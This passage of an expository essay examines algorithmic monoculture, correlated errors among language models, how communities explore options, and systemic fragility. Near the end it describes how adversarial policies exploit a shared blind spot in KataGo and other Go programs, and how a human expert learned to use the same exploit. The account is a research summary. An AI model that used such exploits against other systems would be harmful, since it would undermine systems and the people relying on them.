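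The general proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list must still be better on average than the second name on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. The proof starts with an algorithm as accurate as the recruiters and gradually improves it. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own recruiters. If the algorithm were perfect, the firm would prefer the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the two options are equally good for that firm, and both firms would be better off if both used recruiters. A slightly more accurate algorithm is then enough to make both firms choose it, even though both would still do better if both used recruiters.

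The harm in the three-candidate example is less than 1% of the value of the firms' hires, even at its worst, and it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would keep its recruiters. Above it, where a superhuman algorithm would be by a wide margin, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm.

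### Many firms and many chances

The gap can be much larger in a market with many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which all firms want the same applicants but see only noisy scores. Each firm makes offers to everyone above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. In a monoculture, every firm uses the same score for an applicant. In a polyculture, each firm scores applicants separately, so an applicant gets a job if their best score is above the cutoff.

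An applicant's best score depends partly on luck, but with enough firms, applicants can end up about equally lucky. Suppose each firm's score is off by up to 10 points in either direction, with all errors equally likely. With 100 firms, more than 99% of applicants will have a best score within one point of their true value plus 10, so the better of two applicants will nearly always have the higher best score. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, a polyculture with this kind of noise ends up hiring only the best applicants. Adding firms to a monoculture doesn't correct the errors in its single score, so many poor rankings can lead to better hiring than one good ranking.

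This result depends on how the errors in firms' scores are distributed. Suppose one score in a hundred is a wild overestimate. With 500 firms, more than 99% of applicants will get at least one such score, and the jobs will go to the people with the most inflated ones. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, prove that when very large errors are common enough, true value stops mattering as the number of firms grows, and everyone ends up with the same chance of a job. The exponential distribution marks the boundary between the two results. Normally distributed errors avoid the problem because extreme ones are very rare. To know which result applies to real hiring, we would need to know how often recruiters wildly overrate people.

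### Ten judges who make the same mistakes

Both models also assume that firms in a polyculture make independent errors. The importance of this assumption is easiest to see with a panel that averages its judgments. If each judge's error has variance $s^2$ and the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*, the average of *n* judgments has variance

$$
\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n s^2 + n(n-1) r s^2\right] = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)
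$$

With independent errors, ten judges leave 10% of one judge's variance. With *r* = 0.6, ten judges leave 64% and a hundred leave 60%, so the last ninety hardly help. Dividing $s^2$ by this variance gives the number of independent judges who would do equally well:

$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}
$$

At *r* = 0.6, ten judges count as about 1.6 independent judges, and no panel, however large, counts as more than 1.7. Averaging also does not reduce a bias all the judges share, such as overestimating every answer by 10%.

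Several papers have measured how often language models err together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers and checked their choices against trusted labels. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine developers on two sets of questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used questions that need a rough numerical estimate. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models to forecast 568 events from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform.

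| | Models | Task | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Judging answers | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, two prompts each | Judging answers | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Chen | 15 models | Mixed questions | 0.46 | 2.0 of 15 |
| Chen | 15 models | Harder questions | 0.38 | 2.4 of 15 |
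| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 15 small models | Rough estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 of 30 |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |

Spiro's figure is probably the least reliable. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. All forecasters face the same outcome, so their errors correlate even if their forecasts are unrelated. For example, if two people picked probabilities at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the events happened, their errors would correlate at about 0.86. Spiro contrasts the models' correlation of 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that comparison is fair only if both figures use the same definition of error.

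The other figures are harder to dismiss. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, since models could err together simply because some questions are hard for all of them, and the correlation among leading models' errors barely changed. However, they measured difficulty by how the small models did, and different questions may be hard for leading models.

Buying models from different companies does little to reduce shared errors. In Chen's tests, errors correlated at 0.53 and 0.40 for models from the same developer, and at 0.46 and 0.38 for models from different ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even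 when they came from different companies.

Pairwise correlations can also underestimate how often every model fails at once. Chen tested 67 models on mathematics problems, and all of them failed 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted. That is 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. With only 17 problems, though, a few mistakes in the answer key could account for much of the difference.

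### Is variety worth a loss of accuracy?

Lower correlation is useful only if the judges are good enough. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But on a general test of answer quality, a majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% by themselves. On a safety test, where the leading models were only slightly better than the small ones, the mixed panel scored higher, 71.3% to 68.0%.

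Programming shows a similar limit. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs' outputs by voting. Voting improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently, and no group of models beat the best single model.

Kim and colleagues tested the hiring theories with real résumés and job descriptions, using people's ratings as the standard. When firms used language models, they hired the weakest applicants if they all used the same randomly chosen model, and the best if each used a recent model from one of five companies. The recent models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but the recent models were also more accurate. Applicants got jobs they liked more when all firms used one model, because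 an applicant who got one good offer tended to get many and could choose among them.

### The defense of monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics think. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on the two-firm paradox.

The most common criticism is about exclusion. In 2022 Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues warned of outcome homogenization, in which employers all reject the same people because their algorithms are the same or share components. Hedden and Raghavan reply that monoculture doesn't change the number of jobs. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate will be left without a job whether or not the firms use the same algorithm. A candidate whom both firms rank second will get the second job if their rankings are identical, but may get nothing if they differ.

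Monoculture changes who misses out, which would be especially worrying if it shut out a whole social group. Hedden and Raghavan show that monoculture could make this more or less likely. If every available algorithm ranked some group at the very bottom, a monoculture would be sure to exclude a group, while a polyculture might not. If no algorithm were that biased, a monoculture could not exclude a whole group, but a polyculture still could through an unlucky combination of rankings. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in many.

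The argument about jobs doesn't apply to interviews, because firms can all interview the same people. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If firms had ranked people independently at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuited to the work. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that an interview is worth much if it doesn't lead to a job, but they acknowledge that it can still give someone practice or encouragement.

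They also consider whether monoculture takes away people's control over their prospects. A single algorithm might be easier to game, since everyone can tailor their applications to the same criteria. But a polyculture favors people who can send out many applications. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms ranked people independently at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

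Their first reply on accuracy is that people make correlated errors too. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Even if recruiters' errors correlated at only *r* = 0.3, a hundred recruiters would be equivalent to about three independent ones. The realistic alternative to a shared algorithm is therefore much weaker than the polyculture in the theorems, although three independent opinions are still more than most of the panels in the table provide.

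Their second reply is that firms can look for new information. If every firm uses an algorithm that reads only résumés, a firm that also gives applicants a practical test can find good people whom the others have overlooked. A monoculture can last only if it is accurate enough to leave few such opportunities. But this competition doesn't always prevent harm. In the two-firm example, both firms freely choose to buy the algorithm and still end up worse off.

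### Combining many algorithms into one

Hedden and Raghavan's third reply is that a monoculture can use all the information available to a polyculture. An ensemble is a single algorithm that combines the scores of many other algorithms, for example by averaging them. If all firms use the same ensemble, they form a monoculture, but each decision still draws on many separate judgments.

The simulated market had 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each score was a candidate's true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the ordinary monoculture, all firms used the same score. In the polyculture, each firm had its own score, and in the ensemble monoculture, all firms used the average of those scores. The ensemble monoculture hired the best people, the polyculture was a close second, and the ordinary monoculture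 came last. The order was the same whether firms hired one at a time or all at once, and for every number of firms tested.

The ensemble does better because it uses all the information in every decision, whereas each firm in the polyculture uses only its own. With 25 firms, averaging cuts the noise from 0.5 to 0.1. But both the simulation and the case for polyculture assume independent errors. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, averaging would cut the noise only to about 0.39.

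The ordinary monoculture came last, but its single algorithm was no more accurate than any one firm's judgment, so we can't infer much about superhuman algorithms from that result either. If the algorithm's noise level had been 0.05, the monoculture would have beaten even the ensemble of 25.

An ensemble may also be hard to build. Combining the judgments of human recruiters would require asking all of them about every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. A company could combine several language models much more easily, but the measurements above suggest that their judgments overlap a lot.

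### A limit on the damage

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025), puts a limit on the losses in a more general version of the two-firm model, with any number of firms and any mix of private and shared rankings. When no firm can gain by switching rankings, the total value of the people hired is, on average, at least half what it would be if the firms had coordinated their choice of rankings.

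The proof compares the firms' actual hires with the hires they would have made under the best coordinated plan. Some firms' planned hires have already gone to other firms, but their value still counts toward the actual total. If these people make up at least half of the plan's value, the actual total is at least half of the plan's. Otherwise, at least half of the plan's value was still available when the firms' turns came. Each of those firms could have hired its planned person by switching to the ranking it would have used under the plan. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

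Losing half the value would still be very bad, and the limit can't be lowered in general. Suppose there are many firms and a huge number of candidates, but only two candidates are any good, and they are almost equally valuable. One shared ranking always puts the better of the two first but orders everyone else at random. Another puts both near the top, in random places. Each firm prefers the first ranking because the firm might get to hire first, so the firms almost certainly hire only one good candidate, whereas the second ranking would have led them to hire both. Both outcomes are monocultures, so the loss here comes from sharing the wrong algorithm.

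The theorem assumes that all firms place the same value on each candidate. It also assumes that every ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever it places everyone else. Many standard models of noise meet the second assumption, but a ranking with a systematic bias against some group may not. If the right order may be only 80% as likely as the wrong one, the guarantee weakens from a half to about 39%. With no limit on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

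The proof also assumes that errors in different rankings are independent. Errors by language models from different companies aren't, so the guarantee may not hold for firms that choose among these models. The guarantee also doesn't cover what firms learn or fail to learn over time.

### Giving up on a good option too soon

Hedden and Raghavan call the failure to explore perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. If the first few recruiters who see a good candidate's profile on a hiring platform scroll past it, the platform may stop showing it, and nobody will discover that the candidate was good.

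The model has two slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each of 1,000 people plays the machine with the better record so far, and nobody experiments. In the monoculture, everyone sees all earlier results. In the polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results, apart from a few trial plays that everyone sees at the start. If the better machine has a run of bad luck, people who see those results stop playing it, so the record they see never improves. With several groups, one may keep playing it. If five groups each had an independent 20% chance of giving up on the better machine, all five would do so only about once in 3,000 times.

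In the simulations, the combined results were more likely to identify the better machine when there were more groups. Hedden and Raghavan prove that polyculture has this advantage whenever play goes on long enough. But the advantage is for someone who sees every group's results. Until the groups share their findings, those that settled on the worse machine keep playing it.

A monoculture can explore in several ways. An algorithm can favor options it has little data on, although users who want the best choice today may object. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn already show some lower-rated results to learn about them. People who have unusual tastes or ignore the advice also provide information that everyone else can use.

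Hiring forces some exploration too, because firms can't all hire the same person. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from a pool of 100 candidates, with every firm learning how all the hires had performed. Polyculture still did better than ordinary monoculture. An ensemble that started with all the firms' information hired better people than either, and it revealed who the best candidates were about as well as polyculture did.

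### Do results about hiring apply to strategies?

Both sides of the debate rely on the limit that a candidate can take only one job. The two-firm paradox arises because the second firm has to settle for the second name on the shared list. The same limit supports the defense of shared rankings, because firms that use them still have to hire people further down the list.

Most strategies, such as corner patterns in Go, don't run out in this way, so the two-firm paradox doesn't apply to them. But no player has to use the second-best pattern, so alternatives can disappear. Hedden and Raghavan give a similar example from film awards. If every jury used the same ranking, one actor could win everything, though later ceremonies might choose differently to keep their audience.

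Trading is closer to hiring, because a fund that uses the same model as its rivals but acts later gets only the trades they left. It might find better trades with a less accurate but independent model.

Drug discovery is somewhere in between. Hedden and Raghavan expect companies that share an algorithm to use its advice in different ways, since only one company can patent a given compound. That should keep them from all developing the same molecule, but they could still all choose the same popular target.

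The formula for correlated errors applies wherever a group combines its judgments, as a panel of forecasters or reviewers does. Go players don't average their moves, so a shared mistake affects them differently. If everyone's program underrated a good move, both players would avoid it, so neither would lose to an opponent who played it. Their results would give them no reason to doubt the program, and the move could stay undiscovered for years.

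## Does a shared advisor stop a community from exploring?

Researchers distinguish exploration, trying options of uncertain value, from exploitation, using the best option known. Most of the burden of exploring falls on the person who does it, while everyone who hears the result benefits, so even a community of sensible people can explore too little. An AI system that everybody consults could worsen this problem by giving everyone the same advice, or reduce it by collecting more evidence than any one person could.

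### How a community loses a better method

Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 55%. Doctors know the old rate well but not the new one, so they try the new treatment on ten patients and drop it if fewer than half recover. This will happen about 26% of the time. If an advisor passes on such a result and every doctor drops the treatment, no one will collect the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

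If ten hospitals run their own trials and decide separately, two or three will usually drop the new treatment, but all ten will drop it only about once in 670,000 times. The others keep using it, and their results can later persuade the rest. An advisor could instead pool all 100 results before anyone decides. In the pooled results, the new treatment cures fewer than half of the patients only about 13% of the time.

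| | Chance that everyone drops the new treatment | Average cure rate just after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict after 10 trials | 26% | 53.7% |
| Ten separate verdicts, 10 trials each | 1 in 670,000 | 53.7% |
| One verdict after 100 trials | 13% | 54.3% |

Pooling is best for patients in the short run, but separate hospitals are much less likely to permanently abandon the better treatment. A shared advisor could do almost as well as separate hospitals if it ran more trials before rejecting a treatment. With 1,000 trials, it would reject the new treatment less than 0.1% of the time.

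A community can abandon a better option even without a central advisor, as Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his example, four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who favor it each run a test and get a slightly discouraging result, which has a 40% chance if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. After all four see both results, even the most optimistic puts the chance that the treatment is better at only 46%, so they all stop testing. If the treatment is better, both tests will still be discouraging 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have favored the treatment and tested it again.

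### Learning too fast from a common source

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) models an organization whose members learn from a shared code of rules, procedures and accepted beliefs. An AI advisor that learns from its users and then advises them would play a similar role.

The model has 30 facts, each either true or false, and 50 people who start with random beliefs about them. The code starts neutral on every fact. In each round, each person whose belief about a fact differs from the code's adopts the code's position with a fixed probability. The code also moves toward the majority view among people whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. Eventually everyone's beliefs match the code, and any remaining errors become permanent.

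When people learned quickly from the code, they agreed sooner but knew less in the end. The code can improve only by learning from people who disagree with it, and fast learners give up their correct beliefs before the code has adopted them. Final knowledge was highest when people learned slowly from the code and the code learned quickly from them.

A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a group in which everyone learned at the mixture's average speed. But most of the benefit went to the fast learners, so no one had an incentive to learn slowly. Newcomers could also help because, although they knew less than the people they replaced, they were sometimes right where the code was wrong. When the facts kept changing, an organization without newcomers ended up with beliefs no more accurate than chance, while one that replaced a tenth of its members each round stayed moderately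 accurate.

Nobody in this model can check a belief against reality, so the model probably exaggerates how long mistakes last in fields where people see the results of their choices. Doctors would eventually notice that a treatment was harming most of their patients, but they would be much slower to notice that a treatment they had stopped using was slightly better.

March also points out that reliable methods can make exceptional results rarer. Suppose 101 firms compete, their results follow the same distribution, and only the best result counts. Each firm wins about 1% of the time. If one firm adopts a method that raises its average by half a standard deviation but halves the spread of its results, it will win less than once in 1,500 competitions. A cautious AI advisor could likewise lower a scientist's chance of a breakthrough.

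### Do better-connected communities find worse answers?

Zollman also varied how many of their colleagues' results the simulated researchers could see. In some groups, researchers formed a circle and saw only their two neighbors' results. In others, everyone saw all the results. The fully connected groups reached agreement much faster but were more likely to give up on the better method. Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six people and found that those with more links tended to be less reliable. With fewer links, a run of bad luck discourages only some people, as in Hedden and Raghavan's slot-machine example.

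David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a similar trade-off in 2007 when they simulated communities solving problems with many interacting parts. Communities that shared more improved faster, but then tended to settle on solutions that no small change could improve, even though much better ones existed. Beheim's Go records loosely fit this pattern, since openings were most varied when players formed many small communities.

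However, Zollman's effect seems to require rather special conditions. In his simulations, the new method succeeded 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports the same simulations with other values. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the circle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared when it succeeded 52.5% of the time or more.

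Large groups gained little from having fewer links, even when the methods were nearly equal. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the circle always found the better method, and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds and the fully connected group took 20, and few communities would wait almost a hundred times as long for an improvement of less than one percentage point.

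Having fewer links helped more when researchers updated their beliefs after small batches of data, as in the ten-patient example. Early trials of a treatment for a rare disease might meet these conditions. A Go program's rating of a common opening doesn't, because the program was trained on a huge number of games. The rating can still be wrong because of a flaw in how the program evaluates positions, but these models cover only errors caused by unlucky data.

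Rosenstock and colleagues argue that communities have better remedies than hiding results. They can require more evidence before abandoning a method, or keep some members who continue testing options that look worse. Rosenstock and colleagues also discuss a 2016 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. The circle earns more on average when researchers rarely do this, but the fully connected group earns more when they do it often, because everyone learns from everyone else's experiments. As in Zollman's earlier model, the difference shrinks when the better option is easier to recognize.

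### Why separate groups can invent more

Separation may be more valuable when a problem has several promising approaches and only one needs to work. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines that in 1787 the old phlogiston theory of burning scores 0.51 on the evidence and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry scores 0.49. One experiment then reverses the scores. If all chemists follow the evidence, they all change sides at once, even though the two theories are almost equally well supported.

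The community would do better to divide its effort. For example, ten researchers who all work on the favorite approach might have a 60% chance of solving a problem. Moving two of them to a rival approach might lower that chance to 55% but add an independent 20% chance that the rival works. The chance that at least one approach succeeds would then be 64%.

Kitcher argues that competition for credit can produce this division, because a less crowded approach gives each researcher a better chance of being first. Zollman objects that this requires scientists to work on theories they believe are wrong. An AI advisor could help by telling researchers how promising an approach looks and how many others are already pursuing it. If it only recommended the most promising approach to everyone, they would all pursue the same one, like Kitcher's chemists.

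In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page proved that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group of problem solvers does better than a group made up of the best individuals. In their model, group members take turns improving a solution until nobody can improve it further. Both groups come from a pool that can contain many copies of each solver. If the pool is large enough, the best individuals are all copies of one solver and get stuck on the same solution, whereas the random group almost certainly includes someone who can improve it.

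The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that these conditions practically assume the conclusion, since they require that some solver can always improve on an imperfect solution. She also argued that the random groups in Hong and Page's simulations did well because of their randomness, not their diversity. Daniel Singer argued in 2019 that diversity, properly measured, does explain the groups' success. That same year, Patrick Grim and colleagues showed that a group of the best individuals can outperform a random group when similar solutions have similar values, because expertise then carries over from one problem to the next.

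Thompson's objection makes the theorem weak evidence about human experts, who are rarely copies of one another. The theorem applies better to a group that relies on a single AI system, because ten people who ask the same model for the next step may be little more effective than one. But the theorem doesn't show how much that group would lose, and some problems may have steps that none of the available people or models can find.

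Experiments with people also suggest that some separation can help. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), groups of six mixed ingredients into a virtual medicine. Good mixtures unlocked new ingredients along either of two paths, and the best medicines required discoveries from both. In some groups, everyone could see all the mixtures. The other groups were split into three pairs, and members began visiting other pairs halfway through the experiment.

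The fully connected groups did better at first. But people quickly copied the best mixture, so the whole group followed one path, and none of these groups made the key discoveries on both paths. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups made them. In three of the five that failed, all three pairs had happened to choose the same path. Pairs that consulted the same AI system might make the same choice more often, which would lose the advantage of working separately.

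The result also depends on the task. In an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, groups searched a map for the most valuable location, and the more connected groups did better. Derex and Boyd explain that people in that experiment could move to any point on the map at any time, so copying a mediocre solution didn't trap them. In their own task, each discovery depended on earlier ones, and someone who switched paths had to start again with worse mixtures.

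Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, used a model to look for the best amount of separation between groups. The model divided 600 people into groups that invented techniques, copied one another imperfectly and occasionally exchanged visitors. When people could build on one technique without knowing others, a single large group developed the most complex techniques. Five groups of 120 did best when inventions depended weakly on a variety of knowledge, and ten groups of 60 did best when the dependence was strong. Sixty groups of ten did poorly because small groups kept losing complex techniques through copying errors.

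Visiting too often also removed the benefit, because the groups became alike before developing anything different. An AI system that accurately preserved each group's techniques might make small groups more viable, provided it didn't also tell them all what to try next. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) offers some support for separating these two roles. In its experiment with 16-person networks, people in tightly connected clusters gathered more varied facts but proposed less varied theories.

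### Do people keep what a machine discovers?

An advisor can also widen a community's options by finding something people would have missed. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such discoveries last. Players made ten moves through a network of links that each added or subtracted points. A player who avoided losses could earn up to 2,000 points, but one who accepted three losses of 50 points could reach links worth 400 points each and earn up to 2,650.

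The researchers recruited 1,155 people and placed them in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had learned the game by trial and error. From the second generation on, players saw the average scores of five earlier players, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before playing on their own. They knew that some of the earlier players might be machines but not which ones.

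In the populations without machines, only one person out of 600 discovered the better strategy, and four others then learned it. In the populations with machines, people in the next generation always picked it up, and nine of those 15 populations still used it in the last generation. The average advantage of the populations with machines over those without fell from about 400 points in the first generation taught by machines to about 230 in the last.

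Many people also understood what they had learned. In each generation after the machines, about 30 to 50% of players wrote that one should accept early losses, and they applied the idea to networks they had not seen before. They were doing more than copying a list of moves, the practice Lee Sedol complained about in Go.

In an earlier experiment by Brinkmann and other colleagues, published in 2022, an algorithm's solutions helped the people who saw them directly, but the benefit soon disappeared as people passed the solutions on. In pilot tests for the later study, people found easy strategies without help and couldn't learn strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. Brinkmann and colleagues chose a task between these extremes, so their result shows that machine discoveries can last but not how often they do.

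The machines widened the range of strategies by introducing one that people rarely found, but they also narrowed it, because 90% of the next generation chose to learn from a machine. By the last generation, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine rather than to a person from the first generation. Losing those human lineages did little harm here because the machines' strategy was better. If the machines had been wrong but their scores had still looked good, just as many people might have followed them.

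### Advice that creates new evidence

An advisor that reports only its current best answer relies on existing evidence, while one that explores also recommends uncertain options, records what happens and changes its advice. Brinkmann's machines explored during training, choosing moves at random at first and gradually exploring less. They initially settled on the cautious strategy that most people used and found the better one only later. If the researchers had stopped the training early, people would have had no new strategy to learn from the machines.

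AI agents can stop exploring when they work together. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) had language models choose among options with unknown payoffs. When the agents could see which options were working for others, they all moved to those and stopped trying the rest. Making them search independently fixed this, but they still didn't reliably outperform agents working alone. They also had to learn when to trust another agent's discovery over their own.

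*Agora* (2026) found a similar pattern among AI research agents that shared a record of their work. The first three improvements produced 93% of the total gain. Most later work followed one line of development, and the agents quickly abandoned other approaches. This may be partly because the task had little room for improvement. *Agora* reports that the agents blamed limits in how it scored their results, but nobody tested that explanation.

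Separating people temporarily may work better than separating them permanently. According to the review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), both human and AI groups can benefit from exploring widely before they pool their results. The review also reports that AI agents copy one another imperfectly and with a delay, which preserves some variety but can spread distorted information.

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) compared several kinds of advisor in a simulated community of 100 research teams. Each team made 20 yes-or-no choices about its methods, and the value of each choice depended on some of the others. Teams could experiment, copy a successful neighbor, or ask an AI system that advised on 10 of the 20 choices.

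The simplest advisor told every team what the most successful team was doing on ten of the 20 choices that made up its methods. This produced quick gains but reduced the variety of the teams' methods by 25% on average. In the long run, it helped only if those ten choices were fairly independent of the other ten and teams didn't consult it too often. When the choices were more interdependent, the advice often didn't suit the rest of a team's methods, and teams that consulted it too often did fewer experiments of their own. Communities whose teams could experiment with 15 of the 20 choices often ended up worse off than they would have been without AI.

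Another advisor picked a team at random from the top 10% and recommended its methods. This preserved the gains when the two sets of choices were independent, even if teams asked for advice often, but it didn't solve the problem of unsuitable advice. A personalized advisor, which told each team the single change that would help it most, was useful for a much wider range of problems. When teams used it sparingly, their methods stayed at least as varied as they would have been without AI.

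That comparison probably overstates the benefit of personalization. The personalized advisor was given the effects of changes nobody had tried, while the simplest one was given only what the best team was doing, so part of the personalized advisor's success may have come from better information. Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge that the design is highly idealized, though a version of the advisor that sometimes made mistakes did only slightly worse. Teams gained more from personalized advice when they focused their own experiments on choices the AI didn't cover.

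If an advisor never explores, its users are unlikely to explore enough to make up for it. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, modeled people who each make a short series of choices, such as someone who uses an AI system for several tasks in a row. These people have some reason to experiment early, because what they learn can improve their later choices. But in typical cases the community still explores too little, and its average loss from choosing the wrong options never shrinks to zero.

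In the medical example, suppose the new treatment cures only four of the first ten patients, but the advisor keeps exploring by recommending it to one in 20 of the next 10,000. If it really cures 55%, the chance that its record is still below the old treatment's 50% after those 500 patients is only about 1.4%. Discovering that it is better would lead to about 500 more cures for every 10,000 later patients. If it cures 45%, the experiment would result in about 25 fewer cures than the 5,000 expected with the old treatment alone.

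## When does a shared strategy make a whole system fail at once?

Suppose a region can grow one excellent variety of corn, which yields 100 bushels per acre, or a mixture of ten varieties that yield 95 each. Every variety has its own disease, which strikes one year in 20 and destroys that variety. Over many years, the single variety averages 95 bushels and the mixture about 90. But the single variety leaves the region with nothing once every 20 years, while the mixture loses half or more of its crop only about once in 16,000 years.

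Systemic fragility is the tendency of a whole system to fail at once because its parts share a weakness. A system can be fragile even if it performs well on average. In the example, the single variety yields more than the mixture on average and in 19 years out of 20, so someone who compared the two for a decade would have a 60% chance of never seeing it fail. The mixture is worth its lower average yield only if losing everything in one year is much worse than losing a little in many years. This is often true of food, since a region can store enough grain to cover a small loss but not a total one.

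A whole system can fail at once when people share a weakness, something triggers it for most of them before they can react, and they have no working alternative.

### The corn blight of 1970

To produce hybrid corn seed, companies cross two lines of corn and have to stop one from pollinating itself. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels, which make the pollen. In the 1960s seed companies widely adopted Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, a trait that stops the plant from making pollen and so saved the cost of this work. By 1970 an estimated 85 to 90% of US corn carried the trait.

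The trait also made corn unusually vulnerable to a new strain of southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that had done little damage in the United States. According to Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, scientists discovered the strain in the Philippines in 1961, and it reached the main US corn-growing region in 1969. The epidemic that followed destroyed 15% of the crop, at a cost of $1 billion (at least $6 billion in 2015 dollars). *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the loss at about 16%. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* says the disease "ravaged" 25%, which may include fields that still produced some corn.

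If the loss was 15 or 16%, more than four-fifths of the vulnerable corn survived. Nearly all the corn had the weakness, but the fungus didn't hit every field equally hard.

Counting varieties would have missed the danger. AgWeb quotes the plant pathologist Art Hooker, who noted in the spring of 1970 that seed companies used many inbred lines, so their hybrids varied genetically. But most of those lines had the same cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside its nucleus. Because 85 to 90% of the crop shared one type, the effective number of cytoplasms (the inverse Simpson index) was about 1.2 to 1.4.

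The epidemic lasted just one year, partly because an alternative was available. *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*, from North Dakota State University, explains that seed producers turned to resistant plants, though workers had to remove the tassels by hand. The resulting hybrids performed less well, but they saved the country from losing its whole hybrid crop.

### A weakness that Go programs share

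In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the free program that many professionals study with. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when it examined 4,096 continuations per move, which made KataGo much stronger than any person. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million continuations per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

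The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to amateurs, but it beat KataGo because KataGo misjudged large ring-shaped groups of stones, a mistake that people easily avoid. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a typical game. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before KataGo lost the group, so anyone relying on it would have had almost no warning.

These results are a partial exception to the spinning-top idea that strong strategies rarely form cycles. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so KataGo was further from perfect than its record against people suggested.

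Other programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a player this weak would normally have no chance against a superhuman program. One of the researchers, a Go expert, did much better with the attack after learning it from game records, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

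The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo received two stones when he beat KataGo in July 2026, a head start worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Other players have since used the attack against several other leading programs, so switching to a rival program would not have avoided the problem.

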